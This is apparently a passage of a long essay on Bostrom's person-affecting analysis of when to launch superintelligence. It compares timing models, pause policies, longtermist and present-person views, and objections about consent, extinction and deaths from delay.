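The prospect of longer life makes large risks look acceptable more than the prospect of wealth does, because extra years don't lose their value as extra income does. This holds in two quite different models. If AI could double people's lifespans, even a fairly cautious planner in Jones's model might accept a double-digit chance of extinction. In Bostrom's launch-or-never formula, doubling an average of 40 remaining years to 80 would justify a risk of up to 50%, or 23% with a 3% discount rate.

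Tom Houlden (2024), in a post also titled *The AI Dilemma*, extended Jones's model by adding growth without AI and the possibility of making AI safer during a pause. In August 2025 he reported that the code behind his table of best pauses had mistakenly searched only among nearby options. With corrected code, some pauses were worthwhile. The same error can occur in any model where safety improves in bursts, because a two-year pause can be worse than a one-year pause even when a six-year pause is better than both.

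A 2021 model by Binder, which Bostrom cites, weighs the one-off risk of launching superintelligence against a steady background risk of extinction. Under this model, it is best to launch once another year of safety work would raise the chance of success by no more, in proportion, than the background risk lowers the chance of surviving that year. This is the basic timing formula with a very long life after launch, except that only extinction counts as a loss. If the background risk is 0.1% a year and safety work cuts the launch risk by 10% a year, it is best to launch when that risk reaches about 0.9%, which takes 29 years from a starting risk of 20%. Counting individual deaths, at Bostrom's 2.5% a year, raises the launch threshold to 19% and shortens the wait to five months.

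### Pauses in practice

All of these models assume that someone can choose the launch date. In reality, several companies and governments want different dates, and none of them controls the outcome. Bostrom lists more than a dozen ways a pause, or a campaign for one, could backfire.

A pause in AI development that comes too early might look pointless and leave people unwilling to pause again when it matters. If campaigners warn of disaster and none occurs, people may ignore the next warning. A pause might also drive developers to less careful countries or into secret programmes, and an exemption for national security might push AI towards military uses. Countries might cheat on a treaty, and enforcing it might require a powerful apparatus of control.

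Bostrom also worries about an overhang. If chips and algorithms kept improving during a pause while developers trained no new systems, ending the pause might bring a sudden jump in AI ability that was more dangerous than steady progress. A temporary ban might also become permanent, even if nobody wanted that, because the people in power at each proposed launch date might always be healthy enough to prefer waiting a few more decades.

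One reader answered the list point by point, arguing that several items describe a failed pause and so don't count against one that works. He said a real pause would also cover chips and algorithms, so there would be no overhang. He also argued that large data centres are no harder to control than nuclear material, whose control has not led to global totalitarianism. He thought a pause in 2026 was unlikely to be too early, though one in 2023 might have been.

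He is right that the list doesn't show that racing ahead is better. But a country deciding whether to push for a pause has to weigh the chance of success against the chance of a botched attempt, and he says little about how likely either is. His answer on overhang is also incomplete, because stopping companies from training large systems is much easier than stopping people from thinking of better algorithms.

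The risk depends on the kind of pause. Bostrom considers it relatively attractive for a leading developer to use its lead for extra precautions, because this needs no new authority and ends when a competitor catches up. He estimates the lead at a few months. That is too short for the 1.3-year pause his model often favours, but it might cover the first 3.6 months, which are the most valuable on his assumed rates. A government moratorium could last longer but might become permanent or turn into paperwork that does nothing for safety. A worldwide ban would prevent evasion, but only if strictly enforced. As a middle option, he suggests that the United States and China might agree to suspend large training runs for a fixed period, with inspectors checking that the biggest data centres were idle.

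People who call for a slowdown don't always count the deaths that would occur during a delay. If doom is almost certain, as Yudkowsky and Soares believe, this omission makes little difference. In the basic model, a 99% risk that falls by 1% a year justifies a wait of more than 35 years, even at Bostrom's exaggerated death rate. If the risk is 10% or 20%, the deaths matter much more, and a call for a pause is hard to judge unless its supporters estimate how much safer each year of delay would make the launch.

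Readers argued about this under the web version of Bostrom's paper in 2026. One complained that supporters of a pause avoid giving serious weight to the billions of living people, including their own parents, whom it would deprive of medical progress. Others replied that they feared for their families too, and that rushed AI could harm living people through mass unemployment or by concentrating power. The first reader then conceded that his case for speed depended largely on the risk being low. A reader on the other side put the chance of ruin well above 50%. Two people who gave the same weight to the deaths from delay could still want launch dates about 18 years apart if one put the risk at 5% and the other at 80%, assuming 10% safety progress and the rising death rate.

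## Do the living and longtermists end up with the same AI priorities?

People who count only those alive today and longtermists, who count everyone who might ever live, agree on a good deal about AI priorities. But because they count different people, they can want different launch dates for superintelligence even when they agree on how dangerous it is and how fast safety research is going.

### Where they agree

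Suppose a successful AI launch would give everyone alive 1,400 years. Each percentage point of catastrophe risk then takes 14 expected years from each living person, which is as much as they would gain if the next 14 years were twice as good. Ordinary policies rarely benefit anyone that much. A total utilitarian sees even more at stake, since one percentage point amounts to a trillion future lives even on Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate. Both should put aligning AI far above economic growth or convenience. Someone who counts only the living has less reason to put alignment above saving lives today, because anyone who dies before the launch also misses the long life.

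Both groups also gain from faster safety research. Suppose the risk starts at 50% and people die at today's rates, which rise with age. If researchers cut the risk by 19% a year instead of 10%, the best launch date for people alive today moves from about 15 years away to about 11, and the risk at launch falls from about 10% to 5%. More people alive today would live long enough to benefit from life extension, and humanity would be more likely to survive.

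### What a percentage point is worth

The two groups disagree about how much delay is worth accepting to reduce existential risk. For a total utilitarian, a reduction of one percentage point is worth a delay of more than 10 million years. For people alive today, the same reduction is worth 82 million lives, or about 16 months of deaths at today's rate and only five months at the rate Bostrom uses. The total utilitarian would therefore accept a delay more than seven million times as long as 16 months.

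The launch dates differ far less. A total utilitarian would accept an enormous delay for safety, but a delay that long isn't needed, because waiting longer gains almost nothing once the risk is close to zero. The table assumes that safety progresses by 10% a year and that a successful launch ends all other dangers to humanity. For total utilitarians, the best date depends on the chance that something else wipes out humanity during the wait.

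| Who counts | Yearly extinction risk from other causes | Launch when AI risk falls to | Wait from 20% | Wait from 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| People alive today | left out | 8–10% | 8 years | 15 years |
| Everyone who might live | 1% | 9% | 8 years | 17 years |
| Everyone who might live | 0.1% | 0.9% | 29 years | 38 years |
| Everyone who might live | 0.01% | 0.09% | 51 years | 59 years |
| Everyone who might live | none | 1 in 100 million | 160 years | 169 years |

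In the last row, the only cost of waiting is one lost year out of a future that lasts a billion.

If humanity faced a 1% yearly chance of extinction from causes other than superintelligence, total utilitarians would want superintelligence about as soon as people alive today would. At 0.1%, they would want to wait about 20 years longer. The disagreement depends more on this background risk than on the size of the future. Bostrom thinks the risk looks set to rise without superintelligence, as other powerful technologies emerge, but he gives no figure.

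The two groups disagree much more about when to launch AI if safety progress is slow. Suppose the risk is 20% and falls by only 2% a year, the rate Bostrom assumes once researchers have solved the easier problems. Someone who counts only the living should then launch at once, while a total utilitarian who faces a 0.1% yearly risk from other causes should wait about 70 years.

Binder, whose timing rule for humanity as a whole gives the total utilitarian rows, was surprised by how easily a risk of a few percent could be a rational gamble. In *A simple model of AGI deployment risk*, Binder adds that selfish actors who value their own survival should accept riskier gambles, so spreading safety techniques may not always reduce existential risk. Suppose a company's owners would launch at any risk below 30%, and are holding back because the risk is 40%. If someone publishes a technique that halves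 the risk to 20%, the owners will launch, at a risk far above what a total utilitarian would accept.

### Money for research on ageing

Gustafsson and Kosonen conclude that, besides accepting more risk from AI, people who become longtermists because of their own long futures should speed up technologies that might lengthen life and fund research on life extension, while still working to reduce existential risk. They want the money spent so that, contrary to Keynes's remark that in the long run we are all dead, "some of us may still be alive".

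By a rough calculation, someone alive today can gain more from a better chance of a life-extending cure than from an equal reduction in extinction risk. If they have a 10% chance of a cure that gives them 1,400 years, and otherwise have 40 years left, raising the chance of the cure by one percentage point adds 13.6 expected years. Lowering the chance of immediate extinction by one point adds about 1.8. The added chance of the cure is therefore worth nearly eight times as much to them, and it would still be worth almost twice as much if they started with a 50% chance of the cure. To a total utilitarian, by contrast, whether this generation gets the cure matters very little, and extinction matters more than anything else. The comparison leaves out how hard each point is to gain, which nobody has estimated well.

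Gustafsson and Kosonen's advice to fund life extension also weakens their case for accepting AI risk. People who expect to live longer without superintelligence can wait longer for it. So even a longtermist who gives no special weight to people alive today has a reason to pay for research on ageing, because it would make those people more willing to wait for safe AI. That reason disappears if the money goes into building more general AI systems to do the biology.

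### Outcomes the two views rank differently

In 2003, Bostrom distinguished two kinds of existential catastrophe, extinction and a permanent loss of humanity's potential. People who care only about the living have much to fear from extinction, but they may not mind the loss of potential. The table uses Greaves and MacAskill's main estimate of 10²⁴ future lives to stand in for a future spread across the galaxy.

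| Outcome | Life-years for people alive today | Life-years for everyone |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone alive gets 1,400 years, and later generations settle the galaxy | 10¹³ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Everyone alive gets 1,400 years, and nobody else is ever born | 10¹³ | 10¹³ |
| A disaster kills 99% of people, and the survivors' descendants settle the galaxy | 10¹¹ | 8 × 10²⁵ |
| Everyone alive dies, and conscious AI successors flourish across the galaxy | 0 | 8 × 10²⁵ |
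| Everyone alive dies, and nobody follows | 0 | 0 |

If nobody else were ever born and people alive today died at the rate Bostrom assumes, the last of them would die after about 32,000 years. A total utilitarian would call that an existential catastrophe, because it would be worth less than a trillionth as much as a future in which humanity settles the galaxy, but people alive today would not lose any years of life from the absence of new births.

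The third outcome resembles a case of Parfit's. He compared peace, a war that kills 99% of people and a war that kills everyone, and thought the difference between the two wars was much greater than the difference between peace and the smaller war. On a present-person view, the smaller war is almost as bad as the larger one. The two groups disagree most about the fourth outcome, which total utilitarians would rank near the top and the living would rank at the bottom.

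Counting life-years slightly exaggerates the conflict. A reader told Bostrom that quality-adjusted life-years leave out ordinary people's wishes for their children to have happy lives and for the world not to end, and Bostrom agreed that people have such preferences. Someone who would hate to belong to the last generation has a stake in later ones, even on a view that counts only the living.

These differences also affect the risk estimate. Suppose a launch has a 20% chance of producing a misaligned superintelligence, and that such a system would take control of the future but spare the people on Earth in half the cases. The living then face a 10% risk of death, while total utilitarians face a 20% risk of losing nearly everything. With safety progress at 10%, the living should wait about three and a half years at a 10% risk, compared with eight years at a 20% risk. People who disagree about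 the probability of catastrophe may therefore be estimating different things.

### Longer lives or more lives?

A total utilitarian who thinks every year of life is equally good doesn't care whether one person lives for 700 years or ten people live for 70 each. Gregory Lewis, in *How much life does a man need?*, goes further and argues that the ten shorter lives are better. (He is not the David Lewis who wrote about survival.)

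The universe can support only a finite amount of life, he argues, because food, energy and computing power all have physical limits. Years that go to people who are already alive are therefore years that new people don't get. He then assumes that a gain is worth more when it goes to someone whose whole life contains less welfare, a view called prioritarianism, and that it makes no difference who in particular exists. The value of a world is then

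*V* = *G*(*f*₁) + *G*(*f*₂) + … + *G*(*f*ₙ),

where each *f* is the total welfare in one person's life and *G* is a curve that rises but flattens. A new person starts at zero, where the curve is steepest, so 80 years of life do more good as a new life than as an extension for someone who is already 80. If *G* has the curvature of 0.26 that Bostrom uses for people's own attitudes to long lives, 35 lives of 40 years are worth two and a half times as much as one life of 1,400 years.

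Lewis supports this with an existence lottery. Ten possible people behind a veil of ignorance choose between two worlds without knowing which person they will be. In one world, one of them lives for 700 years and the others never exist. In the other, all ten live for 70 years. He thinks they would surely choose the 70-year lives, because most people prefer 70 years for certain to a one-in-ten chance of 700.

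The same reasoning seems to favour absurdly short lives. Two lives of 40 years would be better than one of 80, four of 20 better still, and so on down to billions of lives lasting a microsecond each. Lewis calls this "Logan's sprint" and answers that childhood is partly an investment. Love, art and raising children are worth far more than anything an infant can enjoy, so the value of a life rises faster than its length at first and more slowly later. The best length lies somewhere in between. In his lotteries, Lewis would choose a certain 60 years over a three-quarters chance of 80, and he concludes that the best lifespan is probably shorter than the one we have. He accepts the implications, including policies that might shorten lives, such as spending some of the health budget on promoting smoking and drinking. Few readers will accept that, and some will take it as a reason to reject a premise.

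The weakest premise in Lewis's argument is that each extra year of life is worth less than the one before. He suggests that this is because people do the most valuable things first. But if adults can enjoy goods that children can't, people who live for centuries may be able to enjoy goods that nobody has had time for. Lewis concedes that his argument fails if the returns to lifespan don't diminish. He also concedes that it loses its force for people who think a person is only a series of experiences, since on that view no lasting person accumulates the value, but he points out that those people have little reason to want life extension either.

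Longer lives take years from new people only once space and resources run out. For the first centuries after a cure for ageing, humanity would be far from the limits Lewis has in mind, and 1,400 years for everyone alive today would use less than a trillionth of the galactic future. But this reply covers only one generation. A society that had cured ageing would be very unlikely to withhold the cure from the next generation, and long lives would eventually leave room for fewer people. Lewis later tentatively favoured life extension.

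He accepts that life extension is very good if only existing people count, but he objects that such views can rank outcomes in a circle. The numbers in this table are welfare levels, and a dash means the person never exists.

| | World 1 | World 2 | World 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Alice | 2 | – | 1 |
| Ben | 1 | 2 | – |
| Chloe | – | 1 | 2 |

Suppose we compare two worlds by looking only at the people who exist in both. Ben is better off in World 2 than in World 1, Chloe is better off in World 3 than in World 2, and Alice is better off in World 1 than in World 3. Each world is therefore worse than one of the others, so none is best.

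A present-person view avoids the cycle because it counts the same people in every comparison. If Alice and Ben are alive now and Chloe isn't, and missing out counts as zero for Alice and Ben, the totals are 3, 2 and 1, so World 1 is best. The drawback is that the ranking can change once Chloe is born, because she then counts too.

If Lewis is right, a longtermist has little reason to hurry for the sake of the living. On that view, when someone dies at 80 and a new person takes their place, total value doesn't fall and may rise. The 62 million deaths a year that give the living a reason to hurry would barely affect the longtermist's choice of date.

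### Can people just wait and see?

Prudential longtermism might seem to make no practical difference, since people can wait to plan for a very long life until they know whether the cure has arrived. If they start now and the cure never comes, they will have wasted part of their only life. Even if they were guaranteed a thousand years, they could revise their plans every decade, so they would gain little by thinking more than a century ahead.

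Waiting to see is good advice about careers, savings or friendships, but it works only if the person lives to see the answer and can still act on it. Neither condition holds for AI. If a launch in 2035 kills everyone, nobody finds out whether a cure for aging would have worked. If governments instead hold superintelligence back until 2055, about a third of the people alive today will have died, and no later decision can help them. Companies and governments will settle the pace of AI long before the answer is known, and their choice will strongly affect whether people now living get a cure.

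The prospect of a long life changes how much people should give up for safety, even if avoiding death in the next few decades is ordinary prudence that needs no new philosophy, as a defender of the objection could say. A one-in-1,000 risk of death takes about two weeks off the life expectancy of someone with 40 years left. If they also have a 50% chance of living another 1,400 years, the same risk takes off nearly nine months.

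The prospect of a much longer life also changes the best launch date. With a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress and the rising death rate, people should wait about eight years if a successful launch gives them 1,400 years, and about 24 years if it gives them only 60. If the longer life is available, anyone who ignores it until it arrives will choose a date 16 years too late by their own standards. The objection is stronger against the strong version, because going from 1,400 years to a million barely changes the date.

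The practical consequences are large for a government or an AI company but modest for most individuals, who have almost no influence over these decisions. Individuals can look after their health, and vote or give money with a longer life in mind.

### Weighing the two views

Many people find both views partly convincing. Bostrom said he was not arguing that the person-affecting stance is correct or that it is his all-things-considered view. He said it could be part of a more complex view, or "a caucus in a 'moral parliament'". He left the impersonal analysis for later and said it might never get done. One reader expected people to quote the paper in support of faster AI anyway.

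One option is to maximise expected value across the two views, the rule Gustafsson and Kosonen use for uncertainty about survival. This needs a common unit, and a natural one is the value of next year to a living person, on which both views agree. With that unit, the impersonal view almost always determines the choice. Greaves and MacAskill's restricted estimate is about 650 times the total for 1,400-year lives, so anyone who gave the impersonal view more than about a 0.15% chance of being right would follow it. On their main estimate, a chance of one in a trillion would be enough. People who distrust tiny chances of enormously long lives will distrust this method too.

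Another rule, which philosophers call My Favourite Theory, is to act on whichever view seems most likely. It avoids the need to compare the views, but it handles changes of mind badly. Suppose someone slightly favours the present-person view today and expects to slightly favour the impersonal view next year. Under this rule, they would pay to speed AI up this year and to slow it down again next year, which wastes their money on either view. Gustafsson and Kosonen reject the rule because of cases like this.

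In a moral parliament, each view gets delegates in proportion to its credibility, and the delegates bargain. A simple way to imitate this is to give the two views equal weight and score each on its own scale. Success for the living is the chance that someone alive today reaches the long life, and success on the impersonal view is the chance that humanity survives both the wait and the launch. The table assumes a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress and a 0.1% yearly chance of extinction from other causes.

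| Launch after | Someone alive today reaches the long life | Humanity survives |
|---|---|---|
| No wait | 80% | 80% |
| 8.3 years (best for the living) | 85.1% | 90.9% |
| 12.6 years (equal weight) | 83.8% | 93.5% |
| 20 years | 77.9% | 95.6% |
| 29 years (best for humanity) | 66.7% | 96.2% |

Both sides should reject an immediate launch. If the wait grows from eight years to nearly 13, the living lose little more than one percentage point and humanity gains twice that. Most of the last 16 years of waiting is a bad tradeoff, because humanity gains less than three points and the living lose 17. The delegates for the living could also agree to a longer wait in return for funding for longevity medicine and cryonics, so that fewer lives would be lost to the wait.

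Compromise gets much harder if safety improves by only 2% a year. Giving equal weight to people alive today and to humanity's long-term future then means waiting less than five years, which gives humanity an 81% chance of survival, compared with 89% after the 70-year wait that is best for humanity. But after that long, someone alive today would have only about a 6% chance of living to benefit from radical life extension.

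## May anyone take this gamble on behalf of everyone?

Even if a launch date balanced the interests of people alive today against those of future generations, somebody would still have chosen it for everybody else. When Bostrom posted his paper on LessWrong, an online forum where people discuss AI risk, several readers objected more to its ethics than to its arithmetic. They doubted that a favourable calculation gives anyone the right to go ahead, and that years of life capture everything people have at stake.

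### Consent

Jan Kulveit, an AI safety researcher, pointed out that a heart patient can refuse surgery, but when Bostrom applies the surgery analogy to AI, a planner who adds up life-years decides whether and when to operate. Bostrom replied that a patient who makes the final decision can still use an analysis of the tradeoffs, and that such an analysis is also useful for AI, regardless of who ought to decide. He expected processes that are neither morally optimal nor fully legitimate to determine the outcome, so people with some influence are left to work out how they might nudge it.

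Häggström complained that the paper never mentions consent, which he took as a sign of "a shockingly elitist mindset". He had already insisted on informed consent in a 2025 paper, *Advanced AI and the ethics of risking everything*. He thinks requiring every person on Earth to agree may be too much, since it would amount to a ban, so he asks for "consent from a solid majority of the world's population" before anyone builds superintelligence.

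Bostrom is right that one can work out what would be good for people without claiming the right to impose it. A doctor can calculate that surgery would add ten years to a patient's life and still need the patient's consent. But this concedes Häggström's main point, because it means even a correct calculation would not give a company or a government the right to launch.

A majority vote is not consent in the medical sense. If five of the eight patients on a ward vote for surgery, the surgeon may not operate on the other three. Nobody can opt out of a superintelligence launch, because it exposes everyone to the risk. If two-thirds of the world agreed to a launch with a 10% chance of killing everyone, about 270 million of the expected deaths would be among people who had said no. A vote makes a decision more legitimate, but it still overrides the people who lose. Children, who have the most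 years to lose, can't vote.

The result of a vote would also depend on the options offered. A 30-year-old with 50 years left, who cared only about living longer, should vote to launch now rather than never if the risk were below about 96%. If the same person could choose to wait, and the risk started at 50% and fell by 10% a year, they should prefer to wait about 22 years. Roughly half the world's population is younger than 30, so if everyone's interests counted, including children's, most people would be better off waiting at least two decades.

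Consent has to be informed, and experts' estimates of the risk range from a few percent to near certainty. People can still consent under such uncertainty, as patients do when they join trials of new drugs after doctors tell them that nobody knows the odds. But those patients usually have few good alternatives, unlike most people alive today.

Häggström guesses that if you asked an average person what chance of dying in an AI apocalypse in 2030 they would accept for the prospect of living to 1,000, they wouldn't answer 95%, 20% or even 1%, but would think the question was crazy. He offers no data for this. Polls about living to 120 can't settle it, because they leave out the risk. A useful survey would state both the risk and the possible gain, and would include waiting as a third option.

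Häggström calls it paternalistic to argue that people are confused about what they want and would, on reflection, agree with the life-years calculation. He doesn't oppose all paternalism, but he does oppose giving people radical life extension at a 95% risk of killing them all.

### Killing 97% so that 3% can live

Bostrom remarks that the probability of catastrophe can stand for the expected share of people killed. One reader combined this with the 97% threshold and imagined a launch that was certain to kill 97% of humanity and give everyone else 1,400 years of life.

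The total years of life gained slightly exceed those lost. About 246 million survivors would each gain 1,360 years, or 335 billion in all, while nearly eight billion people would each lose 40 years, or 318 billion in all. The reader thought almost everyone would find this deal horrible.

The reader then argued that the original gamble is worse. If 97% of people die for certain, the survivors can have children and humanity continues, whereas a 97% chance that everyone dies will probably leave nobody. So anyone who cares even slightly about future generations should prefer the certain deaths, and if those are horrible, the gamble must be too. The reader allowed for changes that would make the certain deaths less unfair, such as choosing the survivors at random or sparing whole circles of family and friends.

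Bostrom replied that the simple model ignores distribution and the diminishing value of extra years, and that his more complicated models include some of these factors. Diminishing value does lower the risk that people should accept, but it doesn't distinguish between the two cases. In both, each person has a 97% chance of death and a 3% chance of a long life, so any curve describing how people value their own years gives both cases the same score.

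The reader similarly argued that the objection applies to the later models, with a smaller number in place of 97%. With a 50% starting risk and 5% safety progress, the best launch date in the basic timing model comes when the risk is still 32%. The more realistic death rate lowers the figures further. With a 20% starting risk and 10% progress, the best date for people alive today is about eight years away, when the remaining risk is about 8%. If the risk stands for the share of people killed, launching then is equivalent to killing about 640 million people with certainty.

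Bostrom's other two replies are stronger. He said there may be reasons to treat a lottery that actively kills people differently from letting technology continue, even if the outcomes match on every measure. He also noted that a random draw gives everyone equal chances but leaves very unequal outcomes, which some egalitarians object to.

| | 97% of people die for certain | 97% chance that everyone dies |
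|---|---|---|
| Each person's chance of a long life | 3% | 3% |
| Expected number of survivors | 246 million | 246 million |
| Inequality afterwards | extreme | none |
| Chance that humanity survives | near 100% | 3% |

The life-years model uses only the first two rows, so it has to treat the cases alike. People who care mainly about equality should prefer the gamble, and people who care about humanity's survival should prefer the certain deaths. The reader's argument therefore works only for people who care more about survival than equality, as most people probably do when the alternative is extinction.

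Part of the horror comes from the idea of someone choosing victims and killing them, whereas a developer who launches a risky system doesn't intend anyone to die. That difference matters less as the risk rises. Few people say a government kills drivers by building a motorway, even though it knows some will die there. But someone who launches a system that will probably kill everyone can't excuse the deaths as an accident. The objection is therefore very strong when the risk is 97%, still strong at 32%, and much weaker at 1%.

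### What people want besides years

Kulveit objected that counting life-years leaves out people's wishes for their children and for the world not to end. He added that people may want to live in a world they understand.

Bostrom thinks that concern for children and concern for parents roughly cancel out in choosing a launch date. He finds that giving extra weight to the worse off slightly favours waiting, because the old then count for more and the people they love are mostly younger. He also thinks AI could help satisfy people's wish to understand the world by explaining things better and perhaps by improving their minds, and he notes that people already use most devices without understanding how they work.

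Another reader doubted that this would satisfy everyone. Many people are conservative about transformative technology, and the prospect of biological immortality may repel them almost as much as the end of humanity would. Assuming a lower quality of life after the launch is a poor way to represent this aversion. In the launch-or-never model, someone who expected to enjoy life only half as much after a launch could still accept a 94% risk, because the extra years outweigh both the risk and the lower quality of life. But people who reject that kind of future don't want it, however long it lasts.

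Bostrom set aside people's wish that the world not end, leaving it for a later impersonal analysis. This is his least convincing reply, because the people who have the wish are alive now. Whether a present-person view should count the wish depends on what makes a life go well. If well-being consists only of experiences, the unfulfilled wish harms nobody, since nobody is left to be disappointed. If well-being includes getting what you want, a grandmother who wants there to be people in 2300 loses something when humanity dies out, even though she would not have lived to see that year.

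Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, argued in a long exchange that people care strongly about humanity's future. He asked readers to imagine that everyone became infertile but otherwise lived happily until they died, and he was confident that practically any elected politician would call this catastrophic. He also cited climate policy, which looks decades ahead, and rules that require nuclear waste to stay contained for hundreds of years.

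Bostrom answered that governments spend far less on such things than on amenities for people alive now, and that their debts may leave future generations worse off on balance. He claimed only that governments act more as if they served the interests of current citizens than as if they cared equally about all possible people. Habryka agreed that governments don't weigh future people equally, but thought this fell far short of indifference to extinction.

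A third reader thought the evidence pointed towards weak concern, since people are having fewer children, they discount the future in their own finances, and emissions keep rising despite decades of debate. This reader also quoted a study by Schubert, Caviola and Faber, which found that, when asked in the plainest way, "participants do not find human extinction uniquely bad". The finding is less damaging to Habryka than it sounds, because people can think extinction is terrible without thinking it uniquely bad, just as someone can think murder is terrible without ranking it far above every other crime.

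Falling birth rates are also weak evidence, because a couple who stop at one child may be confident that other people will keep humanity going, and might feel differently if nobody else could have children.

The timing model can show how strong the concern has to be before it matters. Suppose each person values humanity's survival as much as *H* extra years of their own life. A failed launch then costs them *H* as well as the long life, while dying during the wait costs them only the long life. The risk level at which to launch becomes

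*P* = (*m*₀ − *m*₁)/(*m*₀ + *r*(1 + *Hm*₁/*S*)),

where *m*₀ is the death rate at that time, *m*₁ is the rate after a successful launch, *r* is the rate of safety progress and *S* is the chance of still being alive at the launch. The table uses a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress and the rising death rate.

| Value of humanity's survival to each person | Best wait | Risk at launch |
|---|---|---|
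| Nothing | 8.3 years | 8.3% |
| 40 years of their own life | 8.5 years | 8.1% |
| 1,400 years of their own life | 13.3 years | 4.9% |

Someone with 40 years left who would die today to save humanity should wait only about two months longer before taking the gamble than someone who doesn't care whether humanity survives. The 40 years they would give up are few compared with the very long life they could gain.

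The reader who calculated that people could wait 11 years by giving up a tenth of their life expectancy was asking a different question, which was how long a fixed sacrifice for future generations would let them wait. Giving up a tenth would delay every launch in Bostrom's main table by at least four years, and giving up half would delay them all by at least 28. But this assumes that people would give up the full amount. With a 20% starting risk, giving up a tenth means losing about 112 expected years to cut the risk of extinction by about 12 percentage points. That makes sense only for someone who values humanity's survival at more than 900 years of their own life. Some people may, but we can't tell how many from birth rates or nuclear waste rules.

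Habryka and Häggström also criticised the paper's presentation. Häggström thinks its stated limits let Bostrom disown conclusions that readers will draw anyway, and that he should take responsibility for publishing this analysis first and postponing the other, perhaps forever. In reply to similar complaints from LessWrong readers, Bostrom said that some misuse was plausible, that several of his earlier papers had focused mostly on the impersonal view, and that philosophers routinely work out what follows from a single position. Habryka saw value in that practice but said the paper often states conclusions without the condition they depend on, quoting its unqualified statement that surgery is the appropriate analogy. That statement goes beyond what a one-sided analysis can support, although the paper says more than once that it recommends no policy.

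### Would earlier generations have gambled everything?

Habryka also objected that the reasoning generalises badly. He argued that if earlier generations had followed it, they would have staked everything on extremely slim chances of immortality, and humanity would probably have died out long ago or at least grown much more slowly.

The odds matter here. Suppose an alchemist in 1600 offers a population with an average of 30 years left to live an elixir that will either give everyone 1,400 years or kill them all. By the launch-or-never rule, they should drink it only if the chance of success is above 30/1,400, or about 2%. If the chance were one in a million, drinking it would reduce their life expectancy from 30 years to about half a day, so under the rule they should refuse. People in 1600 also had no means of wiping out the species.

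The rule gives no such protection if the prize is much larger. For a billion years of life, one chance in a million is worth 1,000 expected years, so under the rule the population should drink. Habryka's objection is therefore much more damaging to the strong version of prudential longtermism, which relies on extremely long lives, than to a calculation that uses 1,400 years. The rule also protects people only if their estimate of the odds is accurate. If the alchemist had convinced people that his chances were 5%, they would have followed the rule and died.

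A gamble that can also fail harmlessly brings out a deeper problem. Suppose each generation could attempt a project with a 1% chance of ending ageing, a 10% chance of killing everyone, and an 89% chance of doing nothing. Attempting it gives people who have 30 years left

0.01 × 1,400 + 0.89 × 30 = 40.7

expected years, so a generation that counts only itself should go ahead. If nothing happens, the next generation faces the same choice and should also go ahead. Extinction is ten times as likely as success in every round, so the series ends in extinction about 91% of the time. Every generation acts well by its own standards, and together they almost certainly destroy humanity.

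Safer methods might take 300 years to arrive, and waiting would not appeal to people who would all be dead by then. Yet we exist partly because earlier people had no chance to take this gamble. Someone with a present-person view can reply that if they had tried and failed, we would never have been born and so would have lost nothing. The reply is consistent, but anyone who accepts it must regard their own existence as something their ancestors were free to ignore.

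Our position is better than that of the imaginary generations in Habryka's comparison, unless the pessimists are right about the risk. At a 20% risk, success is four times as likely as catastrophe, and safety research could improve the odds within the lifetimes of most people now living. Future generations might also gain from a successful launch, because superintelligence could protect them from other dangers. These differences make the present gamble more defensible than the comparison suggests, but they depend on the facts about AI, and the rule itself would still allow a generation with much worse odds to gamble.

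### Deaths from delay

The objection that nobody agreed to a launch can also be made against a delay. A government that holds superintelligence back makes a choice for everyone, including the 80-year-old who would gladly accept the risk, and some people will die who would otherwise have lived.

One of Bostrom's readers argued on LessWrong that if you have cancer and someone prevents a cure from being developed in time, that person has harmed you. Another reader answered that you have only missed a benefit. On this view, a factory that gives you cancer harms you, but a scientist who retires a year before finding the cure does not, and neither does an official who refuses to fund the research. The first reader replied that a ban, unlike a retirement, uses force, and that someone who stops an operation by holding a gun to the surgeon's head harms the patient.

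The surgeon example is persuasive because the operation endangers nobody else. If it had a 10% chance of blowing up the hospital, the police could stop the surgeon without wronging the patient, even though the patient might die, because nobody has a right to be rescued at such a risk to others. Banning superintelligence is like stopping this second operation if the risk is substantial, and like stopping the first if the risk is tiny. Whether a delay wrongs the people who die during it therefore depends partly on the size of the risk, which people dispute.

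People who think it is worse to kill than to fail to save can include this in the timing model. If a death caused by the launch counts as much as *k* deaths during the wait, the risk level at which to launch is *k* times lower. The table again assumes a 20% starting risk, 10% safety progress and the rising death rate, and counts only people alive today.

| Weight on a death caused by the launch (*k*) | Best wait | Risk at launch | Deaths during the wait | Expected deaths from the launch |
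|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 years | 8% | 580 million | 640 million |
| 2 | 13 years | 5% | 1 billion | 360 million |
| 10 | 25 years | 1.5% | 2.2 billion | 90 million |

On these assumptions, even someone who thinks killing is ten times as bad as letting die should prefer waiting about 25 years to a permanent ban, although more than a quarter of the people now alive would die in that time. A permanent ban would make sense only if killing were much worse than that, if safety progress were very slow, or if there were an absolute rule against exposing people to such a risk without their agreement.

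That kind of absolute rule would be hard to apply evenly. If building superintelligence requires the agreement of a solid majority, supporters of a worldwide ban could fairly be asked to seek the same agreement, since a ban would also decide the fate of billions of people who had no say. Häggström can answer that a later vote can lift a ban but can't undo extinction. For humanity as a whole, that is a good reason to require consent for launching rather than for waiting, but it doesn't help the 80-year-old, who won't live to see the later vote.
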